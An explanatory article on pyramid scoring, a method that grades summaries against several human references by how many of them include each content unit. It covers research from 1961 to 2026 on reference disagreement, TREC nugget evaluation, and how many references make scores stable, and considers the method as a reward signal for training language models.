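# Pyramid scoring as a reward signal: combining references that disagree about what matters

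## Why do careful people disagree about what belongs in a summary?

Pyramid scoring grades the content of a summary, or of any longer answer, against several versions written by different people. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), at Columbia University, described it in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* as a way to evaluate summarization software. They observed that no text has a single best summary, so a grader should collect several and give a fact more credit the more of them include it. The same count can also be used to train a language model. Disagreement among the writers then matters more, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns credit and away from whatever does not.

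Take a short story that Pichert and Anderson (1976), in *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story*, wrote for a psychology experiment. Two boys skip school and go to the house where one of them, Mark, lives. Mark's mother is never home on Thursdays, tall hedges hide the house from the road, and the side door is always open. Mark shows his friend around: new stone siding, a new fireplace, a musty basement, a den with paintings and a coin collection, a desk drawer where his father keeps cash, a closet of furs, and a bedroom ceiling that leaks because the old roof has rotted. Here are two summaries that one could write of it:

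> Two boys skip school and spend the day at Mark's house, which is empty on Thursdays. Hedges hide it from the road, and the side door is never locked. The house contains furs, a coin collection and a drawer of cash.

> Two boys skip school and spend the day at Mark's house, which has new stone siding and a new fireplace. But the basement is damp, and the roof has rotted and leaks into a bedroom.

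Both summaries are accurate, and it would be hard to call either one bad. The only facts they share are that the boys skipped school and spent the day at Mark's house.

Either text becomes a *reference* when someone uses it as a standard for judging other texts. A *content unit* is a piece of meaning at most a clause long, such as "the roof leaks". Two references can express the same unit in different words. *Salience* is how important a unit is for a given reader and purpose. In the simplest scheme, a unit's *weight* is the number of references that include it, so skipping school has weight 2 here and the roof has weight 1.

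A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. To train it, developers have it write several answers to the same request and score each one with a number called a *reward*. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. The reward is the only information this procedure uses about an answer's quality. If mentioning the leaking roof adds nothing to the reward, a model under a length limit will tend to drop it in favor of something that does. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second model that has learned from human judgments to predict how good people would find a text. Those judgments are usually *pairwise preferences*, in which a person picks the better of two answers.

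### Low agreement since 1961

*The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences* (Rath, Resnick and Savage, 1961) compared people's choices with those of early programs that selected sentences by word frequency. The programs chose nearly the same sentences as one another, while the people varied far more, though less than chance would produce. Passonneau and Nenkova report that six people in the study each chose 20 sentences from each of ten *Scientific American* articles, and that on average all six agreed on only 1.6 of the 20.

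Requiring all six people to agree is a strict test, so 1.6 sentences is a better result than it looks. If six people each picked 20 sentences at random from an article of 100, they would all choose the same sentence in fewer than one article in a hundred. Counting only exact sentence matches can also understate agreement, since two sentences in one article can carry the same fact.

When the judges chose sentences again later, they agreed with their own earlier choices only 55% of the time. Resnick (1961) concluded in *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences, an idea that pyramid scoring later built on.

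Summaries still vary when people write them in their own words. The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of evaluations of summarization systems, collected pairs of human summaries of the same news document. Teufel and van Halteren report in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* that the two summaries in a pair overlapped in 47% of their words on average, across 542 pairs from the 2002 round. Word overlap is at best a rough guide to shared content, because two writers can state the same fact in different words, which lowers the overlap, and summaries with different facts still share names and common words, which raises it.

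Passonneau and Nenkova print four summaries from the 2003 round, each condensing ten articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines to roughly 100 words. All four mention the airline's debt of about $2 billion. Only one reports that the company laid off 5,000 of its 13,000 workers, and only one that the president rejected a government bailout, though neither detail is trivial.

Better instructions don't necessarily fix this. The judges in Microsoft's ARTEMIS project had extensive training, detailed guidelines and qualification exams. In *ARTEMIS* (Jha, Bi and colleagues, 2020), each judge picked important sentences from every paragraph of a document, then narrowed the selection for each section, for the whole document, and finally to three sentences. The further a sentence survived, the higher its importance rating. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46.

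Alpha compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement that would occur if the same ratings fell on sentences at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0, so at 0.46 the judges still disagreed 54% as much as random ratings would. Because the ratings form a scale, small differences count less than large ones. With five judges each choosing three final sentences, an average document had 5.4 sentences chosen by at least one judge, 2.4 by at least two, and 1.3 by at least three. Even when four of the guidelines' designers annotated ten documents themselves, their joint selection matched that of the trained judges only moderately.

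### Can a language model settle it?

A capable model might be able to supply the ranking if people cannot agree. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models from 2023 and 2024 on clinical trial abstracts, meeting transcripts, and sections of papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics. They had each model summarize the documents at five lengths, from 10 to 200 words, and checked which questions each summary could answer. For example, a model gives the condition a trial treated higher priority than the statistical significance of the results if its 10-word summary names the condition but only its 200-word summary reports the significance.

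Repeated runs of the same model ranked the questions almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.98 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). But when 18 experts rated the same questions for importance, the models' rankings correlated with theirs at only 0.24 on average and 0.35 at best, compared with 0.22 for a random baseline. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, came closer to the experts when asked directly to rate the questions. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.53, but with the content of its own summaries at only 0.50.

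Part of the gap arises because the experts also disagreed with one another. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, where conventions about what to report are probably well established, but at only 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics. No single ranking could match all the astrophysicists well. The ratings may also be an imperfect target, since what experts call important may differ from what they would put in a summary. Still, a model that ranks content consistently has not necessarily found the ranking people want.

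### Counting summaries instead

Other recent work counts mentions in summaries instead of collecting ratings. For *GUM-SAGE*, Lin and Zeldes (2025) gathered five one-sentence summaries for each of 213 English documents, from news stories to video blogs. They scored every entity, meaning any person, place, thing or idea that a document mentions, from 0 to 5 by how many of the summaries mention it. In a biography of Albert Einstein, all five summaries would name Einstein, some might name Niels Bohr, and probably none would name Einstein's uncle Jakob. In a later version of the dataset, which Lin and Zeldes (2026) used in *Expect the Unexpected?*, about 84.5% of entities appear in no summary.

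This has an advantage over asking for ratings, because people who disagree about whether Bohr is important almost always agree about whether a given summary mentions him. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, had two annotators make the judgment about mentions for 3,283 entities. Their agreement was 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance.

Pyramid scoring treats a point as more important when more of the reference summaries include it. This relies on the explicit assumption that if one summary misses something important or includes something tangential, by chance or through bias, the others will not systematically do the same.

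Counting how many writers include a fact is a sound way to handle chance omissions. If each of five writers independently has a one-in-five risk of forgetting an important fact, the probability that three or more forget it is about 6%. Counting handles bias only if the writers have different biases. If all five have the same reason for leaving the fact out, the count will be low however important the fact is, and ten more summaries from similar writers will keep it low. Zeldes and Lin concede a version of this in a footnote, after a reviewer pointed out that controversial texts could produce skewed summaries, but they see little risk for their own documents.

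For each training document in GUM-SAGE, a person wrote only one of the five summaries, and four different language models wrote the others. Trienes and colleagues found that models from different companies often agree with each other about as much as models from the same family do. The four model-written summaries may therefore be closer to one opinion repeated four times than to four independent opinions.

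Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, also applied the five-summary count to 3,779 propositions, mostly single clauses, in 32 documents. Among entities that appear in any summary, the largest group appears in all five, whereas the largest group of propositions appears in only one. Summary writers apparently agree on whom or what a text is about but disagree about what to say about them. Some of this may be matching error, because it is harder to decide whether a summary contains a proposition than to spot a name. Agreement between annotators was 0.65 under the strictest rules and rose to 0.84 when Zeldes and colleagues ignored the loosest matches and treated duplicate statements as interchangeable. But pyramid scoring uses units of about this size, so single mentions are normal there too.

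### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements are slips, which happen when people lose concentration, misread, or forget the instructions. Some of the volunteers who wrote summaries for GUM-SAGE included facts that weren't in the document, and Lin and Zeldes had to correct them. Annotators slip too. When Teufel and van Halteren showed two annotators where their markings of one text differed and let each make corrections without discussion, agreement rose from 0.86 to 0.95. But we shouldn't attribute the low self-agreement from 1961 (55%) entirely to slips, because someone choosing between two equally good sentences may pick one today and the other next month without being wrong either time.

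Careful people disagree partly because some summarize better or know the subject better than others. Teufel and van Halteren discarded 20 summaries of one news story because the English was too poor or the text too long. Knowledge matters more in technical fields. All three physicians in the study by Trienes and colleagues gave the statistical results of a trial the top importance rating, but a lay writer might leave them out. In *The Pyramid Method* (2007), Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown acknowledge that weighting units by how many writers include them assumes the writers are equally capable.

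What belongs in a summary depends on its purpose and audience. In the study that the story of the two boys comes from, Pichert and Anderson divided the story into 72 ideas and had students rate the importance of each, some reading as a burglar and others as a prospective homebuyer. The two rankings correlated at 0.15. Within each role, the average ratings of one half of the students correlated with those of the other half at 0.91 or better, so carelessness cannot explain the difference.

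Goetz, Schallert and colleagues (1982), in *Reading in Perspective*, repeated the experiment with police officers, real estate students and education students. Average ratings from the burglar's and the homebuyer's point of view correlated at 0.02. When the professional groups were given the same role, their ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.96. Without a role, the correlations between groups fell to around 0.6, which suggests that readers who aren't given a purpose supply some of their own. The astrophysicists in the study by Trienes and colleagues may have done this too, as they seem to have had different readers in mind when they rated how important it was to report a paper's broader context. Two gave it the lowest rating, saying experts could fill it in, while another gave it a 4 out of 5.

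People who share a purpose can still disagree about what deserves attention because their values differ. Pichert and Anderson cite a review of 31 studies of the televised 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debates, in which viewers tended to recall statements they agreed with from their own candidate and statements they disagreed with from the opponent. Recall differs from summarizing, but two partisans writing up the debates from memory would start from different material, and each might produce an account with nothing false in it.

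Counting references cannot distinguish these four reasons for disagreement. Suppose five people summarize the story and only one mentions the leaking roof. The other four may have meant to include it and forgotten, or they may not have known enough about houses to see what a rotted roof would cost. They may have been writing for burglars, or they may have thought it unkind to broadcast the state of a family's home. The roof has weight 1 in every case. Distinguishing the cases requires information that the count discards, starting with who wrote each reference and for whom.

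## How does pyramid scoring turn several references into one score?

Early DUC evaluations compared each new summary with a single reference. Software cut the reference into clauses, and a judge estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of each clause's meaning the summary expressed. Nenkova and Passonneau observed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) that this procedure gave some human summaries scores as low as 0.1 and some machine summaries scores as high as 0.5. They attributed much of this to the single reference, since a summary loses credit wherever its writer chose different content from the reference writer. Their alternative uses several references, and the judge decides only whether the summary contains each content unit.

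### From references to tiers

Pyramid scoring starts with several people reading the same documents and writing reference summaries of the same length under the same instructions. Nenkova and Passonneau took the four 100-word summaries that DUC already had for each of three sets of about ten news articles, and asked students with strong verbal skills to write six more per set.

An annotator then looks for content that the references share, starting with similar sentences and working down to smaller parts that mean the same thing. One set of articles covered the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland. Four of the references have a sentence about the suspects:

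| Reference | What its sentence reports | Accusation | Year of indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two Libyans under indictment since 1991 were still in Libya in 1998 | yes | yes |
| B | Prosecutors indicted two Libyans in 1991 for blowing up the jet | yes | yes |
| C | Libya sheltered two Libyans whom the US and Britain accused of the bombing | yes | no |
| D | Prosecutors indicted two Libyan suspects in 1991 | yes | yes |
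| **Weight** | | **4** | **3** |

The official accusation is one content unit, with weight 4. The date of the indictment is another, with weight 3. The rest of the four sentences makes up nine other units.

Annotating even this small example takes some judgment. Reference C has "accused" where the others have "indicted", and the sentence in D doesn't name Lockerbie, so the annotator has to get that from the rest of the summary. Nenkova and Passonneau deliberately gave no formal definition of a content unit. The annotator writes a plain label for each one and revises it as more matches turn up. When only one reference has some information, the annotator splits it into clauses and treats each clause as a unit.

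Nenkova and Passonneau each annotated the summaries about Philippine Airlines to see whether two people would find the same units. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha. The resulting scores differed by 0.03 or less for three of the summaries and by 0.08 for the fourth. These results are good, but both annotators had helped invent the method.

Units with the same weight form a tier. The top tier holds the units that all the references include, the next tier those that all but one include, and so on down to units found in only one. The lower tiers are usually larger, hence the name "pyramid". They also keep growing as references are added. Four 100-word summaries yielded about 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten yielded about 60.

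### Scoring a new text

The annotator now checks which units a new text contains and adds up their weights. A unit that appears in no reference has weight 0. If the pyramid has n tiers, and Dᵢ is the number of the text's units that belong to tier i, the sum is:

D = 1 × D₁ + 2 × D₂ + … + n × Dₙ

A raw sum would favor long texts, so the method divides it by the highest sum that a text with the same number of units could reach. To find this maximum, one takes units from the top tier, then from the next, until the number runs out. For a text of X units, with |Tᵢ| standing for the number of units in tier i:

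Max = Σ (i × |Tᵢ|) + j × (X − Σ |Tᵢ|), with both sums running from i = j + 1 to n

Here j is the lowest tier that the ideal text needs. The first part of the formula adds up the weights of all the units in the tiers above j, and the second adds the weights of the units from tier j that fill the remaining places. The pyramid score is D ÷ Max.

Suppose a pyramid built from four references has two units of weight 4 and four units of weight 3. A new text has four units: one of weight 4, two of weight 3, and one that no reference contains.

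D = 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 10

An ideal four-unit text has both units of weight 4 and two of weight 3, so j = 3.

Max = (4 × 2) + 3 × (4 − 2) = 14

The text scores 10/14, or about 0.71.

The ideal text can include any two of the four units of weight 3, so six different texts reach a sum of 14 and score 1. Some of these texts have only half their content in common. The method therefore allows for several equally good summaries of the same documents, but texts can differ without penalty only when the units they swap have the same weight. If a writer replaces one of the weight-3 units with a fact that only one reference mentions, the sum drops to 12 and the score to 0.86.

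### Two ways to divide

Nenkova and colleagues call this the *original* pyramid score. Their *modified* score keeps D but computes Max for a text with as many units as the average reference.

Suppose the four references in the example also contain four units that are mentioned only once each. The weights of all ten units then sum to 8 + 12 + 4 = 24. Each weight is the number of references that mention the unit, so the average reference has 24 ÷ 4 = 6 units. An ideal text of six units has a sum of 20, and the sum for every new text is now divided by 20, whatever the text's length.

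| New text | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|
| A single unit, of weight 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| The four-unit text from above | 10/14 = 0.71 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| The six most heavily weighted units plus four that no reference contains | 20/24 = 0.83 | 20/20 = 1.00 |

The original score resembles precision, the share of a text's content that is relevant, so a writer can get full marks for one well-chosen fact. The modified score resembles recall, the share of the relevant content that the text includes. Padding doesn't lower the modified score, which matters a good deal when a model is trained on it. A very long text could even score above 1, although Nenkova and colleagues report that this never happened in practice, because people include some lesser facts before they have used up the important ones.

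The modified score also takes less work. To find X for the original score, an annotator must split the whole new text into units, including material that matches nothing in the pyramid. Many of the 26 annotators who checked summaries against finished pyramids in the 2005 DUC evaluation said they weren't sure how to do this splitting. On the six topics that two people annotated, alpha for agreement about which units a summary contained ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. Their scores differed by about 0.06 on average, and slightly less for the modified version. Scores can be close even when annotators disagree about units, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the sum and different units can add up to the same total.

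### What the count takes for granted

Each reference adds 1 to the weight of every unit it includes. This makes sense if the writers are equally capable, as Nenkova and colleagues assume. In the story of the two boys, an experienced surveyor's mention of the rotted roof counts as much as a bored student's mention of the new fireplace.

The sum also treats the units as independent, though they often aren't. A summary that gives the year of the Lockerbie indictment also implies that there was an indictment. Nenkova and Passonneau had the impression that the less common unit typically depends on the more common one. They left such relations out, partly because independent units make it easier to measure agreement between annotators, and named this omission as one of the method's two drawbacks, along with the labor it requires.

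Ignoring dependence does little harm when the dependent unit adds a detail, but it is more serious when the unit is a qualification. Suppose all four references say that a drug worked in a trial, and one adds that it worked only in men. A summary that omits the restriction loses only one point of weight but misleads the reader about the main finding.

Making weights equal to counts is also a choice. Nenkova and Passonneau call this assignment "the most natural and intuitive" and say that the method doesn't depend on it. The procedure would work with other weights, but the results could change. In the example, a text with one unit of weight 4 and one of weight 1 has a sum of 5, and loses to a text with two units of weight 3, which has a sum of 6. If the weights were the cubes of the counts, the first text would win by 65 to 54. The references don't determine which ranking is right. Nenkova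 and colleagues also describe the option of giving all units in the pyramid equal weight, in which case the extra references only lengthen the list of acceptable content.

Nenkova and Passonneau argue that no representation of a text's content can be the correct one, because summarizers have different knowledge and goals, and that a pyramid represents only an "emergent consensus" about the content that people recognize most often. They calibrated the method to what people do when they summarize, because judgments about summaries had proved unstable. A high weight is direct evidence that writers tend to include a fact, but only indirect evidence that the fact is important.

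### Automating the count

Building a pyramid by hand is slow, and attempts to automate it began almost at once. *Automation of Summary Evaluation by the Pyramid Method* (2005) describes an experiment that matched content by counting shared words and grouping similar phrases. Gao, Warner and Passonneau's *PyrEval* (2018) represents phrases as vectors (lists of numbers), which are close together when the phrases have similar meanings. It uses these vectors both to build the pyramid and to score new summaries.

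Another approach was to make the human work easier. For *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) had two online workers each extract eight short statements from every reference. They drew 32 statements at random per topic, and five other workers judged whether a new summary contained each one. The summary's score is the percentage of those statements it contains. The method doesn't weight statements or merge those that mean the same thing. Shapira and colleagues considered merging too difficult for untrained workers.

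The random draw still reflects the weights. If the workers extracted every unit from every reference, a fact in all four references would enter the pool four times and a fact in one reference once. The average score would then equal the summed weights of the units in the text divided by the summed weights of the whole pyramid, or 10/24 = 0.42 for the four-unit text. When Shapira and colleagues compared summarization systems, their scores correlated with the original pyramid scores at 0.81 on the 2005 DUC data and 0.74 on the 2006 data. In some topics with poor results, the 32 sampled statements missed important information.

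*Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (Zhang and Bansal, 2021) uses a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another to check whether a text contains each unit. The score is the weighted sum divided by the total weight of the pyramid, so no text of ordinary length can reach 1 when the references differ. A fully automatic version also replaces the hand-made units with short statements of who did what to whom, which software extracts from each reference.

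These later versions often run on datasets such as CNN/DM and XSum, two large collections of news articles with one reference summary each. With only one reference, every unit has weight 1, so the score is the share of that writer's content that the new text contains, and it doesn't measure agreement between writers. The same is true of *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which addresses a different weakness, the vague definition of a unit. Annotators turn each verb in a reference into questions and answers, such as what someone developed and who developed it. A summary that mentions the development of a vaccine but not the British firm behind it earns partial credit, while an all-or-nothing unit would give it none. On 500 news summaries, this produced about 17 question-answer pairs per reference, compared with 11 units under an earlier scheme. Because the score counts pairs, a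 sentence that yields more of them affects the score more, even if its content is no more important.

Scoring individual summaries requires more carefully made units than ranking whole systems, because averaging over many summaries hides a lot of error in the individual scores. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written units with several automatic substitutes, the crudest of which treats each sentence of a reference as a unit. On XSum, where the references are about 20 words long, every version ranked whole systems almost as human pyramid scoring did, with correlations of 0.94 or higher. For individual summaries, the correlation was 0.70 when the units were human-written, 0.58 when they came from GPT-4, and 0.37 when they were whole sentences.

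### Voting on a fixed list

Question answering has its own version of the method. The US standards agency NIST runs the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test their systems on the same tasks. From 2003 to 2005, one task was to collect the essential facts about a subject such as AARP, a US membership organization for older people. An assessor used all the systems' answers and their own research to write a list of *nuggets*, facts that an answer either contains or doesn't. The assessor labeled each nugget "vital" if a good answer must have it and "okay" if it was worthwhile but not required.

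Only vital nuggets counted toward recall, so an answer without any scored zero. For one question, about the F-16 fighter jet, the sole vital nugget was that the first ones date from 1974. In 2004, the median answer scored zero on 41 of 64 questions. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, proposed to replace the single assessor's label with a vote. They gave the existing lists to nine more people, who marked each nugget as vital or okay, which made ten votes with the original. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. The results for AARP were:

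| Weight | Original label | Nugget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | vital | Is the largest organization for seniors |
| 0.9 | vital | Admits members from age 50 |
| 0.8 | vital | Has over 30 million members |
| 0.7 | vital | Is the largest organization whose members pay dues |
| 0.2 | okay | Relies on volunteers for most of its work |
| 0.1 | okay | Spends a lot on research and education |
| 0.1 | okay | Earns millions *for* endorsing products |
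| 0.1 | okay | Earns millions *from* endorsing products |
| 0.0 | okay | Shortened its name to attract baby boomers |

Recall is the total weight of the nuggets in an answer divided by the total weight of the whole list, which is 3.9 here. An answer with the top two nuggets and the one about volunteers gets 2.1/3.9, or 0.54. Under the old rule it got 0.50 because it contained two of the four vital nuggets. An answer that mentions only the volunteers and the research spending rises from 0 to 0.08. With enough voters, the number of questions from 2004 on which the median answer scored zero fell from 41 to 23. Lin and Demner-Fushman kept the existing penalty for long answers.

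These weights resemble a pyramid's, but they record opinions instead of choices. Someone labeling a list can call everything on it vital, whereas someone writing a 100-word summary can include the volunteers only by leaving out something else. Adding up votes may also produce a mix of facts that no actual reader wants. However, Dang and Lin (2007), in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*, found that scores from nugget pyramids correlate highly with those from methods that model an individual user.

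Fixing the list first saves a lot of work, but a fact that isn't on it can never gain weight, even if all ten voters would have called it vital. New voters can only reweight the listed facts, while each new reference in the original method can add units. The voters also inherit the first assessor's mistakes. The AARP list has two nearly identical nuggets about endorsements, and an answer that covers the point could get credit for both. NIST never meant the lists for other readers, and the voters had to make "snap judgments" from them without seeing any documents.

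Lin and Demner-Fushman acknowledge that important nuggets may be missing but say their experiments suggest the tradeoff is worthwhile. But the experiments can't really settle this. All ten sets of votes apply to the same lists, so agreement among the resulting scores doesn't show what the lists leave out.

### Vital and okay, twenty years later

The labels returned in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o read the relevant passages for each question and keep a running list of at most 30 nuggets. The model then labeled each nugget vital or okay, and they kept the top 20. Finally, it judged whether each answer supports a nugget fully, partially or not at all. The main score is:

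number of vital nuggets the answer fully supports ÷ number of vital nuggets on the list

For some questions, NIST assessors edited the model's list, which took about one hour per question, or wrote their own, which took about two and a half hours. Either way, a nugget's importance depends on the opinion of a single person or model. Nobody counts how many writers would include the nugget, and every vital nugget carries the same weight.

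Capping the list also reduces accuracy somewhat, according to *RAVine* (2025), a test for AI search agents. *RAVine* raises the limit to about 56 nuggets, which would cover all the vital nuggets for 95% of its questions.

When Pradeep and colleagues ranked systems across all questions, the fully automatic scores largely agreed with those from human-edited lists and human checking. The correlation was 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When they ranked systems on each question separately, the correlation averaged only 0.49. Using the human-edited lists and automating just the checking raised this to 0.66, so a good part of the disagreement came from the lists. Pradeep and colleagues consider the automatic scores inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. That is a concern for using them as a reward signal, because training would reward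 answers one at a time.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which four models proposed nuggets independently and GPT-4.1 merged the lists. Assessors or models also matched each nugget to the part of the question it answers, such as athletes' pay in a broad question about sports and society. An answer covers a part if it fully supports at least one of the matching nuggets, so three facts about pay add no more coverage than one. This partly accounts for related units, which the original pyramid treats as independent.

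The importance labels are still "vital" and "okay". The merging step removes duplicates, and the score doesn't depend on how many models proposed the same nugget. Counting the proposals would restore something like pyramid weights, though they would measure agreement among models instead of people.

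## How many references does a stable score need?

Published answers range from two to about forty, mostly because the studies wanted different things to be stable.

Nenkova and colleagues scored each of their ten summaries of a document set against pyramids built from the others, varying how many references they used and which ones. With one reference, a summary's score depended heavily on who had written that reference. In one case, it ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8.

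To see how many references would remove the luck, they treated the scores from nine references as correct, and counted two summaries as equally good if those scores differed by less than 0.06. Then they checked how often smaller pyramids misjudged a pair:

| References | Equal summaries look different | Different summaries look equal | Better summary looks worse | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
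| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The middle columns give the chance of each error among the pairs where it could occur, and the total column covers all pairs. Reversals disappear at four references. At five, most of the remaining errors are missed differences, so Nenkova and colleagues recommend four or five references. When they ranked five summaries at once, the ranking from four references correlated at 0.87 with the nine-reference ranking, compared with 0.41 for a single reference.

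Using the nine-reference scores as the benchmark makes these results look somewhat better than they are. Every small pyramid is built from some of the same nine references, so its scores must partly agree with the benchmark, and a pyramid of eight references is nearly identical to the full one. The table shows how well five references represent these particular nine, but five may be less representative of the references that other people could have written.

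### Why another study needed 20 to 30

Teufel and van Halteren concluded that a stable ranking on one text takes 20 to 30 references. They had 20 human and 16 machine summaries of a news article on the Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. They drew two random sets of references from the human summaries, allowing repeats, ranked all 36 summaries against each set, and measured the correlation between the two rankings. With one reference per set, the average correlation was 0.48 for this article and 0.20 for a BBC report on the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. With ten references per set, the average for the Kuwait article was 0.76, but individual scores varied so much that they called the ranking almost random. The correlation passed 0.9 at 19 references.

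Van Halteren and Teufel's first estimate, in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, was even higher, at 30 to 40 references. The paper used 50 summaries of the Fortuyn report, 40 of them by Dutch students writing in English. The number of references needed depends on who writes them. Rankings based on sets of ten references by the more experienced writers, all native or near-native speakers, correlated at 0.74, while rankings based on sets from ten of the students correlated at only 0.55 to 0.63.

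In 2007, Nenkova and colleagues argued that the two results don't conflict. They imagined six systems that score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 against one pyramid, and the same numbers in reverse order against another. The rank correlation is −1, but their rule treats scores less than 0.06 apart as tied, so all six systems tie under both pyramids. They chose 0.06 because two annotators scoring the same summary typically differed by about that much.

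This explains much of the gap, though probably not all of it. Two noisy rankings agree less with each other than either does with the truth. If their errors are independent and equally large, each ranking's correlation with the truth is roughly the square root of their correlation with each other, so Teufel and van Halteren's 0.76 would correspond to about 0.87. They also used the human summaries they were scoring as references, so a summary's score jumped whenever a draw included it. Both effects make the required number of references look higher.

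Treating small differences as ties makes sense for deciding whether a new system is better than an old one, but it is harder to defend for a reward. A training algorithm will favor an answer that scores 0.68 over one that scores 0.65 unless its designers add a threshold, and a threshold may stop rare content from counting. In the four-reference example from the previous section, a unit that only one reference mentions adds 1/20, or 0.05, to the modified score. With a threshold, a text that includes the unit would tie with an otherwise identical text that leaves it out.

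### Two voters, or five

Lin and Demner-Fushman asked how many people need to vote on a fixed list of nuggets. They compared the system rankings from pyramids of one to ten voters with the rankings each voter's labels produce alone. Adding a second voter improved agreement significantly, but further voters made no significant difference. They still recommend about five voters, because the number of questions on which the median answer scores zero kept falling up to that point.

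Voting needs fewer people than writing references because everyone starts from the same list and can disagree only about the labels. The drop in zeros is also partly due to the scoring rule, which gives a nugget credit as soon as one person calls it vital. An extra voter can therefore give weight to more nuggets but can't reduce any nugget's weight to zero.

NIST tried the method on a larger scale in 2006, with nine sets of labels for 75 questions and 59 submissions from competing teams. Dang and Lin report that a submission's average score under the pooled votes correlated at 0.987 with its average under one assessor's labels. For single questions, the correlation was 0.870. Pooling also made the test more sensitive. It distinguished 617 of the 1,711 pairs of submissions, compared with 557 under the single assessor's labels.

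One of the nine sets came from the original assessor, who labeled the nuggets a second time. For a question about Prince Edward's wedding, the assessor changed the label for the couple's long courtship from vital to okay, so even one person's labels are a sample of those that person might have chosen.

### More topics or more references?

Rankings of whole systems can be stable with very few references if there are enough topics. Owczarzak and Dang (2009), in *Evaluation of automatic summaries*, used data from a NIST evaluation with 48 topics and four references for each. They ranked the systems using one randomly chosen reference per topic, then ranked them again using a different reference per topic, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98.

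They then kept all four references but used only one topic at a time. Rankings from two different topics correlated at 0.33 for ordinary summaries and 0.27 for summaries that update an earlier one. When each ranking used 24 topics, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.90.

Some of the disagreement between topics is real, since a system can handle one subject well and another badly. In *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues (2006) report that on one difficult document set, one of the four best systems was from the bottom group overall and another was close to it. They distinguished more systems with four references per set than they had with seven the year before. They attribute this to better systems, clearer instructions and more training for the annotators, so the number of references isn't the only factor.

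Current automatic metrics show a similar gap between systems and single texts. *ROUGE*, the most common, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. *References Matter* (2025) tested it on 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each, scoring each human summary against the other ten. For a typical article, these scores spanned about 35 points out of 100, while the scores of all the summarization systems' outputs spanned less than 20. One version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to rank systems as consistently as BERTScore, a metric that compares meanings, did with one.

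More references didn't necessarily make the scores more accurate, either. For summaries by four recent language models in a different collection, the scores correlated only weakly with human ratings of individual summaries, and adding references either didn't change that correlation or slightly lowered it.

Research on ratings has faced the same choice between covering more items and collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice, but it had only three ratings per item to draw on. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated much larger numbers and treated differences among raters as a separate source of uncertainty. In those simulations, collecting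 as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items.

Spreading the budget over more prompts also won't average out the preferences that writers share if the same five people write the references for every prompt. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows a similar problem with ratings. In its simulations, the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the model accounted for habits that a rater carries from item to item. Those numbers don't transfer directly to references.

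### The list keeps growing

A set of references can produce a stable ranking and still miss content that other people would include. Nenkova and Passonneau found many more content units in ten references than in four. The 50 summaries of the Fortuyn report contained 256 units, although no single summary had more than 55, and the total showed no sign of leveling off as summaries were added.

Only three of the 256 units appeared in all 50 summaries, and together they say that Fortuyn was murdered. As van Halteren and Teufel lowered the bar, the list grew slowly at first:

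| Share of summaries that include the unit | Number of units |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| At least 90% | 5 |
| At least 75% | 11 |
| At least half | 19 |
| At least 30% | 45 |
| Any | 256 |

So 237 of the units, or 93%, appeared in fewer than half of the summaries.

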